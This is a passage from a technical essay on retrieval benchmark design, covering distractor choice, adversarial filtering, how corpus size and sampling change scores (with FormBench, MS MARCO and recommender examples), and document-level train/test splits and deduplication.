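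A builder can check whether the balancing has worked by scoring simple rules, such as always choosing the longest, the shortest or the first candidate. In a list of five, each rule should be right about 20% of the time. On 500 items, a score above about 24% suggests that length or position still helps predict the answer. A builder can also test how length affects a particular model. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) lengthens either the correct option or a wrong one without adding useful information, so that "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". For a patent passage, the builder could add a standard sentence about the scope of the invention. If the model's choice changes, it is responding to something other than the evidence.

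### Distractors that one model finds hard

A tempting way to make a benchmark harder is to run a strong model and keep whatever it gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering, and it treats the selecting model unfairly. Suppose that systems A, B and C are equally good and each fails on 20 of 100 items. Any two of them share ten failures, and all three share five. Their scores depend on which items the builder keeps:

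| Items kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those that A fails | 20 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Those that A or B fails | 30 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Those that both A and B fail | 10 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The same thing happens when A selects the distractors. Some of the wrong passages A ranks highly are hard for every model, but others rank highly because of errors peculiar to A. A model built on the same base as A probably shares many of these errors and loses points as well. Rassin and colleagues found the opposite bias in gold labels, where a keyword system scored higher when BM25 picked the labelled passage.

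In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to remove easy items from four tests of inference and common sense, then scored all the models on the remaining items. In almost every case, the model that had done the filtering fell several places in the ranking. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On one test of inference, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models had filtered it. With scores so close together, a few items could change the order.

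Using several selectors spreads the penalty among them. In the invented example, keeping items that either A or B fails puts A and B on equal terms and cuts C's advantage over A from 50 points to 17. Keeping only items that both fail leaves that advantage at 50 points. For distractors, this means taking a fixed number from each selector, rather than keeping only the passages that fool all of them. For example, a builder could take one from BM25, one from each of two unrelated embedding models and one from the gold passage's own document. The builder should also record which selector supplied each distractor, so that users can check whether a system does unusually badly on the distractors it selected.

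Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more items on which human annotators had disagreed, and they expect a group of filters to do the same. Some of these items are hard, but others are ambiguous or have the wrong label. In a retrieval benchmark, a distractor that several good systems rank above the gold passage may be correct, so it should be among the first that an expert reads.

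## How distractors and corpus size change the score

An item's difficulty depends on the query, the gold passage and the distractors together, so changing the distractors can greatly change a benchmark score even if the queries and labels stay the same.

### The same queries in two corpora

FormBench shows this on a large scale by running one set of queries against two corpora. Venugopal and colleagues started with 590,247 US patents on products such as medicines, cosmetics, coatings and foods, and cut them into about 3.1 million passages. They put passages from different patents into groups of three, each with a gold passage, a hard negative that shares many of the gold passage's technical terms and a soft negative that shares few. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote questions that only the gold passage in each group answers.

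Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether a formulation scientist might realistically ask each question, and next tried to pick the gold passage from the three in shuffled order. About 72% of the questions passed, which left 55,352 at a total cost of $904. The 5,459 test queries come from patents that supplied no training queries.

Both corpora contain the same 63,000 or so gold passages and negatives, plus about 930,000 other passages. In the random corpus, these come from patents that play no part in any query. The structured corpus instead adds every remaining passage from each gold passage's own patent, then fills up with complete patents from the same branches of chemistry. The table gives nDCG@10 on both:

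| System | Random corpus | Structured corpus | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Embed, untrained | 0.265 | 0.232 | 87% |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained on FormBench | 0.4835 | 0.4085 | 84% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 | 4% |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.183 | 0.006 | 3% |

On the random corpus, OpenAI's large model scored about four-fifths as high as the untrained Qwen3 model. On the structured corpus, all four commercial models in the test, two from OpenAI and two from Voyage AI, lost more than 95% of their score.

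### Why the commercial models failed

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the geometry of the vectors. They think the commercial models recognise formulation chemistry as a subject but give all the passages within it nearly the same similarity to the query. On the structured corpus, the top result from OpenAI's model had a cosine similarity only 0.096 higher than the hundredth's. For the models trained on FormBench, this gap was 0.177 to 0.206. But a ranking depends only on the order of the similarities, so a model with a narrow gap can still put the right passage first. The gap was also measured only on the structured corpus, so it isn't evidence that anything changed between the two corpora.

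The make-up of the corpora also counts against this explanation. The queries come from six broad fields and share one corpus, so the structured corpus covers all six. The random corpus comes from the same pool of formulation patents, so unless its mix of fields is very different, the gold passage for a coatings query competes with about as many other coatings passages in either corpus. The clearest difference between the corpora is whether they include the rest of the gold passage's own patent.

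Those extra passages can't explain the collapse either. The average patent in the collection has about five passages, and a patent would need to be roughly 580,000 characters long to have a hundred. Yet the recall@100 of OpenAI's large model fell from 0.568 to 0.045, so the gold passage dropped out of the top hundred for more than half of the queries. Recall@100 barely changed for BM25 (0.865 to 0.837) and the untrained Qwen3 model (0.581 to 0.572). If the structured corpus held dozens of new passages that looked like better matches than the gold one, BM25 and Qwen3 should have ranked some of them above it too.

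A fault in the index is another possibility. Of the five example searches that Venugopal and colleagues publish, three have a suspicious top result from OpenAI's model:

| Subject of the query | Gold passage | Top result |
|---|---|---|
| Scuff-resistant house paint | Patent 11,230,645 | Patent 11,230,654, on coated calcium carbonate |
| Corrosion in car coolant | Patent 12,215,272 | Patent 12,215,273, on oilfield brine |
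| Coatings on catalyst particles | Patent 10,059,594, fourth passage | The same patent, third passage |

If the vectors were misaligned with the passage numbers, the model could find the right vector but the index would return the number of a passage stored nearby. The paper attributes the wrong result for the coolant query to the patent class and year that the two documents share, but the passages contain only the technical description. Patents with neighbouring numbers often cover related subjects, so the first two results could still be coincidences. The other two examples don't show this pattern.

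The suspicion fits the overall results, though. The four models whose scores collapsed are the only ones whose vectors came from a commercial service, while the team computed the rest on its own machines. The team reproduced a published score for OpenAI's model on another chemistry benchmark (0.780 against 0.775), but this validates the scoring code, not the index of the structured corpus. Searching that index with the text of a few hundred gold passages would test it directly, because each passage should come back first if the index is sound. Until someone does this, the score of 0.009 is poor evidence that commercial models can't tell similar chemical passages apart.

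### What the three-passage check leaves open

The smaller losses of the other systems are more believable, but their cause is uncertain. Claude Haiku checked each query against three passages from three different patents, but not against the other passages in the gold passage's own patent, which often describe the same composition again. Neighbouring passages share up to 200 characters of text. The structured corpus adds all of these passages as wrong answers.

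Only a few other passages from the gold patent would have to outrank the gold passage to lower the score this much. nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.63 when the gold passage moves from first place to second, so if this happened for a quarter of the queries, the average would drop by 0.09, which is all that BM25 lost. In the search about catalyst particles, the six models other than OpenAI's ranked the gold passage third or fourth, and the trained Qwen3 model put another passage from the same patent first. That passage is an error because it lacks the thermal conductivity the query requires, but others from the gold patent may well be correct. Rescoring every system while ignoring the other passages from the gold patent would show how much of the loss they cause, and it needs no new labels.

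Passages in other patents can also answer a query correctly. One query asks for the maximum crystallite size of molecular sieves used in low-viscosity lubricants, and all seven models ranked the gold passage 90th or lower. The answer, about 0.5 microns, comes from an earlier patent that the gold passage cites. Any other lubricant patent that summarises the same earlier patent would answer the query equally well. Missing labels like these limit how high a model can score, and the limit may be lower in the structured corpus.

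The expert checks have the same limit. Four formulation scientists ranked the gold passage above its two negatives in 93.1% of 72 judgements. One of the paper's authors did so for only 78.6% of 200 queries. GPT-4o chose the gold passage for 85.7% of those 200, well below its 92.6% on the full sample of 1,000, so these queries may have been unusually difficult. These figures suggest that most gold passages answer their queries better than two particular alternatives, but the checks did not cover the other million passages.

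FormBench's graded score has a separate problem. It gives the gold passage a grade of 3, the hard negative 2 and the soft negative 1, although Claude wrote each query so that neither negative would answer it. Under the nDCG formula, these grades are worth 7, 3 and 1 points before the discount for rank. The best possible ordering earns 7 + 3/log₂(3) + 1/log₂(4), or 9.39 points. Here are three possible results for one query:

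| Top results | Binary nDCG@10 | Graded nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold first, neither negative in the top ten | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Hard negative first, gold second | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Hard negative first, gold second, soft negative third | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The graded score is therefore higher for a system that puts a wrong passage first than for one that finds the gold passage and rejects both negatives. Training, however, treats the hard negative as wrong and moves its vector away from the query, so a model that learns to do this perfectly loses a quarter of the graded score. The published graded scores are also lower than they could be if each query had one negative of each kind. BM25 would then get at least 0.280, but its reported score is 0.222, so some queries probably have several labelled negatives. The binary score, which Venugopal and colleagues use as their main measure, is much easier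 to interpret.

### Changing only the wording of the query

Benchmark designers can vary the queries while keeping the corpus fixed. Venugopal and colleagues kept the same gold passages and distractors but had GPT-4o rewrite 1,500 test queries, in up to three rounds, to remove words that also occur in the gold passage. The average overlap, weighted towards rare words, fell from 0.687 to 0.264.

| System | Original queries | Rewritten queries | Change |
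|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.085 | −77% |
| Qwen3-Embed, untrained | 0.238 | 0.123 | −48% |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained on FormBench | 0.415 | 0.216 | −48% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.009 | 0.006 | −33% |

BM25 went from well ahead of the untrained Qwen3 model to behind it, and the trained model went from 1.1 times BM25's score to 2.5 times. This is direct evidence that queries written from the gold passage inflate keyword search scores. Results on the original queries also support this, since BM25 scored 0.192 on the quarter with the least overlap and 0.508 on the quarter with the most.

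Some of the fall may have occurred because rewriting made the queries vaguer, which would make them harder for every system. Nobody has checked that the rewritten queries still mean the same thing as the originals. Vagueness may explain most of the embedding models' losses of around half, in which case only BM25's additional loss reflects its dependence on shared words.

### How many of the distractors are hard

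The two FormBench corpora differ in several ways at once. The long-prompt experiment by Gao and colleagues gives better control, because it keeps the length of the prompt fixed and changes only the share of hard distractors. To measure how early the damage comes, they calculate a drop ratio:

Drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard)

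If every hard distractor did equal damage, the ratio would be 0.1. The earlier ratio of 0.58 is for Qwen2.5-7B on general-knowledge questions. Most combinations of model, dataset and length gave ratios well above 0.1, but some were near 0.1 or negative. Each accuracy was measured on only 200 questions, so its standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points. Because the ratio divides one difference in accuracy by another, it is very imprecise when the total fall is small.

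Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B support the attention explanation. Gao and colleagues found that, in the small group of attention heads that pick out relevant text, a word from a hard distractor drew on average about 340 times as much attention as a word of filler. When hard distractors make up a tenth of the text, they therefore take about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

Prompt length also affects accuracy. In another experiment, the team started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and removed distractors in steps. One version began with 80% hard distractors and had only those removed, while the other began with 80% random passages and had only those removed. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens were left. The results diverged only near the end, at 27,000 tokens, when the first version had 3% hard distractors and the second had 97%.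 Benchmark builders who add hard distractors to a prompt should therefore remove the same amount of other text, so that the result doesn't mix the effects of length and distractor difficulty. Luo and colleagues matched their random documents for length for the same reason, and found a clear effect in one model of three.

This suggests a way to save money when building a benchmark of long prompts. If a hundred hard distractors cause most of the drop in score in a prompt of 128,000 tokens, experts can check those hundred closely and the builder can fill the rest with random passages, which are much less likely to answer the question by accident. This is worth testing on a small sample first, because the experiments used Wikipedia passages and fairly small models.

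### Needles in court opinions

The text around an answer can also affect the score, even when the answer's wording stays the same. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a short statement in a long unrelated text and asks the model to find it. In *Beyond the Haystack*, Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on such tests carries over to legal documents. They used US court opinions released after July 1, 2024, which the models had not seen in training.

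The models had three tasks. In 62 cases they had to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision, in another 62 whether the opinion mentioned a certain author, and in the last 100 whether the opinion cited a certain case. Half of the citations in the last task were fakes with two digits swapped. The models read each opinion in its normal order, with the order changed over short stretches, and fully shuffled. The fully shuffled version stands in for a needle-in-a-haystack test, because the text around the answer no longer helps the model find it.

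| Model | Normal order | Local shuffle | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8% | 73.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.5% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 55.9% | 80.6% |

Every model did best on the fully shuffled text and made 1.8 to 3.4 times as many errors when the text was in normal order. Gemini's errors also grew 3.1 times as fast with the length of the opinion in normal order. Srikumar and colleagues conclude that standard needle tests consistently overestimate recall in legal documents. They suggest that models follow the argument from sentence to sentence when they can, and scan for the requested item only when the text makes no sense.

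Position in the text did not explain this pattern. But the team never hid a statement in unrelated text, so the evidence about standard needle tests is indirect. The questions also have only two possible answers, so chance is 50%, and most ask whether a name or number occurs anywhere, which is a different task from finding the paragraph that states a rule. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may have a smaller gap. Even so, a test that takes the gold passage out of its judgment seems a poor way to estimate how well a model reads judgments. Knappich and colleagues avoid this problem with a long-prompt format that presents a complete patent in its original order.

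### A formula for the size of the pool

Suppose that each distractor has a probability q of scoring higher than the gold passage, independently of the others. The gold passage comes first only if all n distractors score lower. Each does so with probability 1 − q, so the expected accuracy is:

Accuracy = (1 − q)ⁿ

*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) expresses the same relation as the probability that at least one wrong passage scores higher than the right one. If each distractor has a 1% chance of doing so (q = 1%), the model gets 96% of items right with four distractors, 37% with a hundred and almost none with a thousand. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on lists of five passages and still perform very poorly when searching a large corpus.

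Real queries differ in q. A claim full of rare technical terms may have almost no competitors, while a claim about "a device comprising a processor" has thousands. The expected accuracy is therefore the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over the queries, which is not the same as using the average q in the formula. The table compares three invented sets of queries, all with an average q of 1%. In the last set, q varies smoothly, with many values near zero and a few large ones. It follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, for which the average of (1 − q)ⁿ is 99/(99 + n).

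| Number of distractors | Every query at 1% | Half at 0%, half at 2% | Smooth variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 50% | 1% |

The three sets look identical with four distractors, but with a thousand their accuracies are 0.004%, 50% and 9%. Variation between queries makes the accuracy curve fall more slowly, because the vulnerable queries fail early and the remaining ones are less likely to fail as distractors are added. A five-candidate test can't show which curve a system follows, however many items the test has.

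Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, prove a general version of this. They study classification, for example recognising a face among k people, but the problem has the same structure. They show that the average accuracy with k candidates is the (k − 1)th moment of a distribution that does not depend on k. The proof assumes that the candidates are random draws from one population and that the system scores each candidate separately. Hand-picked hard negatives violate the first assumption. Embedding models satisfy the second, but a language model that compares five passages in one prompt does not.

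Estimating accuracy on a small pool from results on a large one is much easier than the reverse. Suppose a system has ranked the full corpus of N distractors and b of them are above the gold passage. The chance that a random sample of n distractors contains none of those b is C(N − b, n)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging this chance over the queries gives the exact expected accuracy with n distractors, so a builder who saves the gold passage's rank for each query from one full search can calculate accuracy for every smaller pool without running the system again.

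### What happens when a real corpus grows

Reimers and Gurevych measured the effect on MS MARCO, the web search dataset. They began with an index that held little more than the gold passages for 6,980 queries, then added random passages in steps. The embedding models were small ones that they had trained themselves. The table gives MRR over the first ten results:

| Passages in the index | BM25 | Embedding model trained without hard negatives | Embedding model trained with hard negatives |
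|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.799 | 0.890 | 0.915 |
| 100,000 | 0.639 | 0.711 | 0.794 |
| 1 million | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.561 |
| 8.8 million | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.286 |

The model trained without hard negatives led BM25 by nine points in the smallest index but had no lead in the largest. A version with vectors of 128 numbers instead of 768 was already slightly behind BM25 at a million passages. The model trained with hard negatives stayed ahead of BM25 at every index size, so these results don't show that keyword search is better in general.

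Part of the fall could come from unlabeled correct passages, since a larger index contains more of them. To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych repeated the experiment with strings of random letters in place of real passages. BM25 never ranked a random string above the gold passage. The embedding model trained without hard negatives did so for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings in the index, and for 8.5% with 100 million.

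These two figures also show that q varies widely between queries. If every query had the same q, a failure rate of 2.1% at 100,000 strings would imply that almost every query fails at 100 million, but only 8.5% did. A small group of queries must be very vulnerable to random strings, while most are hardly affected.

FormBench has a similar experiment on its random corpus, so the doubts about the structured index don't apply to it. Venugopal and colleagues tested ten embedding set-ups with different fractions of the distractors, three times for each fraction. These are the nDCG@10 scores for five of them:

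| Model | About 23,000 distractors | Full random corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embed, trained on FormBench | 0.746 | 0.484 |
| Voyage-4-large | 0.538 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-Embed, untrained | 0.518 | 0.265 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.497 | 0.213 |
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.341 | 0.053 |

Voyage-4-large ranks second in the small corpus and fourth in the full one, although the distractors are random in both. A company that chose a model based on a sample of 23,000 passages would probably choose the wrong one for a collection of a million.

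The ranking of whole search pipelines can also change as the corpus grows. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, compared four pipelines on a mixed collection that they enlarged from about 5,000 to 200,000 documents. A simple pipeline was best at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one, which retrieves more chunks and merges those that belong together, was best from 25,000 onwards. At 200,000, its nDCG@10 was 13.7% higher in relative terms (p = 0.003). However, the retrieval test had only 93 queries, and the differences at 25,000 and 100,000 documents were not significant, so the corpus size at which the order changed is uncertain.

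*SAG2* (2026) found an even larger effect on business documents. It uses 500 questions from EnterpriseRAG-Bench to test a search method that combines BM25 with a model that judges relevance. On the smallest collection, which has 1,144 documents including the benchmark's deliberate traps, the new method and an agent that browses the files give equally good answers. On the largest, the new method is almost 32 points ahead. Since the smallest collection already contained the traps, the difference came from adding ordinary documents.

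But a larger corpus doesn't always change the ranking of search systems. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, has about 100,000 documents and tested the effect of adding roughly nine times as many web pages. The ranking stayed the same. BM25's benchmark scores even rose, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. The simple formula doesn't allow for this because it assumes that adding passages leaves the scores of existing passages unchanged. The embedding models' benchmark scores fell, but nobody had judged the new pages, and some of them may have been useful.

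### When a small sample picks the wrong winner

The order of systems by score can change only if the systems fail in different ways. In an invented example, two systems search a corpus with 10,000 distractors for each query. System A always ranks exactly 50 distractors above the gold passage. System B ranks none above it for 60% of the queries and 5,000 above it for the other 40%.

On the full corpus, System A never puts the gold passage first and scores 0%, while System B scores 60%. Now suppose a builder saves effort by drawing four random distractors for each query. System A fails only if the sample includes one of its 50 troublesome passages, so its expected accuracy is about 0.995⁴, or 98%. System B still gets the easy 60% right. For each of the other queries, a random distractor beats the gold passage half the time, so System B succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Its total is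 60% + 40% × 6.25%, or 62.5%.

| Random distractors per query | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 (all) | 0% | 60.0% |

System B overtakes System A at 102 distractors. These are expected values, so adding queries would only make the wrong result more precise.

System A has perfect recall@100 because the gold passage is always in 51st place, so it could still be the better choice for an examiner who reads a hundred results. But the four-distractor test mostly measures how often the gold passage ranks above an average passage, which is 99.5% of the time for System A and 80% for System B, and so it doesn't measure recall@100 either.

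In research on recommender systems, it had become common to rank the one relevant item against a small random sample of others. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, call a measure consistent if sampling preserves the order of any two systems on average. They show that recall, average precision and nDCG are inconsistent. AUC, the share of irrelevant items that rank below the relevant one, is consistent, and it gives no special weight to the top of the list.

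Krichene and Rendle give an example with 10,000 items and five test cases. One recommender ranks the relevant item second in one case and between 212th and 5,342nd in the others. Its mean reciprocal rank is 0.101, ten times that of a recommender that always ranks the relevant item 100th. When the relevant item is ranked against only 99 random items, the order reverses, with the first recommender scoring 0.325 and the second 0.630. Krichene and Rendle also found a reversal with real recommenders on film ratings, where the worst one scored best on the sampled measures.

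They propose a correction, which scales the rank in the sample up to the full collection before calculating the score. If the relevant item ranks r̃ among itself and m sampled items, and the collection has n items, the estimated full rank is:

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

This helped identify the right order in their experiments but made the scores noisier. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) develops more estimators of this kind. But the correction is far too coarse for a list of five. With 10,000 distractors in the corpus and four in the sample, first place in the sample gives an estimated rank of 1 and second place gives 2,501. System A's true rank of 51 is between these, and no correction can recover it from four random passages.

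Carefully chosen hard negatives reduce the problem because they come from the top of a ranking, and the top-ranked passages determine the score on the full corpus. If the list for System A included even one of its 50 troublesome passages, the system would fail the item, just as it does on the full corpus. But each system has its own troublesome passages, so a list drawn from one system's errors is unfair to that system. Krichene and Rendle advise avoiding sampling wherever possible. It is usually possible for BM25 and embedding models, since ranking a million passages for a few thousand queries takes little computing time once the index exists. Sampling is harder to avoid for language models that must read every candidate. For these, the builder can have several different search systems rank the full corpus, give the language model the merged top results, and count the item as a failure if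 the gold passage is not among them.

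## Splitting the data by document

The split between training and test data affects only systems that learn from the training part, whereas distractors and corpus size affect every system's score. BM25, for example, scores the same on a given test query however the data is split. But some of the largest gains described so far, such as that of Qwen3-Embed on FormBench, came from training on a benchmark's own queries. Someone who plans to search new documents needs to know how much of such a gain would carry over. The usual way to find out is a document-level split, in which no document contributes to both the training and the test data.

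### What a model learns from one document

Suppose the hospital monitor patent from the bottle example contains the gold passages for ten queries, and a builder uses eight of them for training and two for testing. A model can learn from the eight that this patent uses "flask" for a bottle and "lid" for a cap. That helps with the two test queries, but perhaps not with queries about a patent whose drafter chose different words.

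The model can also learn which paragraphs tend to be correct. Most patents have a few paragraphs that summarise the invention, and examiners may cite them against many claims. If one paragraph is gold for four of the ten queries, a system that always picks it is right 40% of the time without using the query. The patents that Knappich and colleagues used have 116 paragraphs on average, and a random choice among that many would be right less than 1% of the time.

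Sibling questions (questions about the same document) often share answers as well. A dependent patent claim includes every feature of the claim it refers to, so training a model on the gold passage for claim 1 gives it part of the answer for a claim 2 that depends on claim 1. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) cites a count by Lewis and colleagues showing that, across three sets of general-knowledge questions, 58% to 71% of the test answers also occurred in the training data and 28% to 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase there.

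Memorising documents is acceptable when a system will be used on the documents it was trained on. A law firm, for example, might train a model on questions about its own 500 contracts and then ask new questions about the same contracts, and a split by question is the right test for that use. A published benchmark normally has to predict how a system will do on documents it has never seen, and a split by question is misleading for that purpose.

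### Why splitting by question fails

A builder might assign each question at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. If each document has ten questions, a test question's document stays out of training only if the other nine questions about it also land in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

| Questions per document | Test questions with no sibling in training |
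|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.00005% |

With ten questions per document, the average test question has 7.2 other questions from the same document in the training set. A larger benchmark doesn't lower the chance that a test question shares its document with a training question, because that chance depends only on the number of questions per document and the proportions of the split.

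Elangovan and colleagues measured the effect on AIMed, a collection of biomedical texts in which a system has to decide whether a sentence describes an interaction between two marked proteins. A sentence that names three proteins produces a separate item for each pair, so a random split puts almost identical sentences on both sides. They divided the items into ten parts, once at random and once with every document kept whole, and tested three models on each part in turn:

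| Model | F1, random split | F1, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| ConvRes | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |

All three models lost 13 to 14 points and stayed in the same order, so the random split would have been enough for a user who only wanted to know which model was best.

More recent results show that the order can't be relied on. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested methods for detecting when a language model has answered incorrectly. Their main dataset, ScientistQA, asks the model which of two scientists fits a description, and it has several questions about each person. One detector reads the model's internal activations. The other, which the team developed, removes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference changes. The scores are the probability that a detector rates a random correct answer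 above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Each person on one side only | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Keyword removal | 0.908 | 0.917 |

The two detectors score almost the same on the random split, but they differ by 14 points on people who weren't in the training data. The activations probably contain information about particular people, which the first detector learned to use.

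The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.730 where its table gives 0.765, and the two columns come from slightly different test procedures. But a further experiment supports the lower figures. Tong and colleagues applied detectors trained on ScientistQA, unchanged, to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The activation detector scored 0.753, close to its result when the data were split by person and far below 0.904. The new questions may differ in difficulty, so the close match could be partly coincidence.

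Neither comparison involves retrieval or uses legal, patent or financial documents, so the effect in those fields could be smaller or larger. A builder can measure it by training two copies of the same model and scoring both on the same test questions. The first copy's training set contains no documents from the test set. For the second copy, the builder replaces some of the training questions with an equal number of sibling questions, which come from the same documents as the test questions. Any difference in score then comes from the siblings, because the test questions and the amount of training are the same.

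### Choosing the right unit

A document is not always the right unit to keep together. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a dataset that was split by the wrong unit. The classifier was meant to judge from a patient's message how urgently the patient needed care. A program had expanded 184 symptom phrases into a million messages by adding greetings, times and closing lines, and the urgency label depended only on the phrase.

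Bayizere held out whole families of messages, and two checks confirmed that no family and no exact message appeared on both sides of the split. Yet all 114,321 test messages contained a phrase that was also in the training data, so a model could score well by remembering the label of each phrase. Nobody read the line in the file where the program had recorded the leaked share, 100%, when it made the split.

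In a patent benchmark, the equivalent mistake is to separate the applications but let the earlier patents that examiners cited against them appear in both training and test data. The test queries are new, but the model may have learned which paragraphs of a cited patent tend to be gold. PANORAMA's split may allow this. If the benchmark is supposed to test search in unfamiliar patents, separating the cited patents matters most. If possible, the builder should keep each application and its cited patents on the same side of the split.

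### From documents to families

After choosing the unit, the builder has to group documents that share much of their text into families. Official records are the best place to start. Patent offices record which earlier applications a patent claims priority from, and courts give related judgments the same case number.

Text comparison finds copies that the records don't show, but it misses others. In a later version of the KinyaMed data, most symptoms had one phrase in the patient's voice and another in a relative's. The two phrases often began with different characters and shared few words, so grouping by text separated them for 60 of 61 symptoms. Bayizere fixed this by using the authors' own list of which phrases described the same symptom.

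*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure for grouping items by similarity, tested on peptides (short chains of amino acids). The procedure links any two items whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then treats all items connected by a chain of links as one group. If contract A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together even if A and C have little in common. Each group is then placed whole in either the training set or the test set.

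Such chains can join most of a collection into one group, which makes a useful split impossible. In that case, the procedure divides the large group where the links are sparse, assigns the pieces, and deletes every training item still linked to a test item.

They trained two models to predict how strongly peptides act against bacteria, with training sets of equal size for each split. The scores are correlations between the predicted and measured strength:

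| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Groups from a standard clustering tool | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's lead over the simpler model disappeared once closely related peptides were on the same side of the split. The standard tool had left some similar pairs on opposite sides, which may explain why its splits gave intermediate scores. But strict separation discarded about a fifth of the 11,059 peptides, judging by the average sizes of the final sets.

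The threshold should depend on how the system will be used. Lavertu and colleagues recommend sampling the items users will bring, measuring how close each is to its nearest training item, and choosing a threshold that gives the test set similar distances. A company whose new contracts mostly follow its old template would allow more similarity than one that reviews contracts from unfamiliar parties. This seems sensible, because a test set with no resemblance to the training data could be harder than the real work.

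### Assigning the groups

The builder should assign groups at random within each source or subject. Holding out the last part of a sorted list can skew the test set badly, even when no document is split. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a collection of 294,369 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918. Most are scanned periodicals, but 2,714 are clean transcriptions from another library. Sorting the documents by identifier and holding out the last 1% of the text would have put all the transcriptions in the test set.

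Distractors for test items should come from test documents, as the gold passages do. If the gold passages in a candidate-list test come from held-out patents but the distractors come from patents that also appear in training, the gold passage is the only unfamiliar one on the list. A trained model could then find it without comparing it with the claim. Paraphrased queries, translations and passages with an altered fact should also stay on the same side of the split as their originals.

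The rule also applies to any model that helps build or score the benchmark, such as a reranker that selects distractors or a judge that grades answers. *ECPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) split its data by document and trained one of its evidence checkers only on annotations from the training documents.

### Measuring the overlap that remains

Copies of a document can end up on both sides of a split if they have different identifiers. Kocur removed 418 near copies of other documents from his collection before splitting it. He then held out a random 1% of the documents from each source and measured each one's containment, the share of its five-word sequences that also occur in the training data. Of the 2,944 held-out documents, 51 had a containment of at least 0.9. They included newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice and books that two libraries had scanned.

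The earlier search had missed these copies because its threshold was a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and the duplicate newspapers scored about 0.75. Jaccard similarity, which FormBench uses to measure term overlap, is the number of items two documents share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It is also low when a short document is part of a long one. If a side letter has 500 five-word sequences and all of them appear in an agreement with 10,000, the Jaccard similarity is 0.05 but the containment of the letter is 1.

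Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more into the training data and repeated the test until none was left. This took three rounds and moved 180 documents, about 6% of the held-out set. Moving them keeps all the training data but removes from the test set the kinds of document that tend to have copies, so a contract benchmark could lose most of its standard agreements. Deleting the training copies instead would preserve the mix of test documents.

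A retrieval benchmark should also run the test on each gold passage separately. A long patent may share only one paragraph with the training data, giving a containment of 0.01, but that paragraph may be the gold one. Word matching can't find translations, and Kocur notes that it misses editions with different spelling. An embedding search for the nearest training passage would find some of these, but someone has to read the results because similar passages are not necessarily copies.

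Any overlap that remains can still be useful if the builder reports scores by similarity. Elangovan and colleagues did this for ChEMU, where a system has to find the names of chemicals in patents. For each test text, they found the most similar training text by counting shared words:

| Similarity to nearest training text | Share of test texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 10% | 85.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 60% | 93.7 |
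| 0.75 to 1.00 | 30% | 96.7 |

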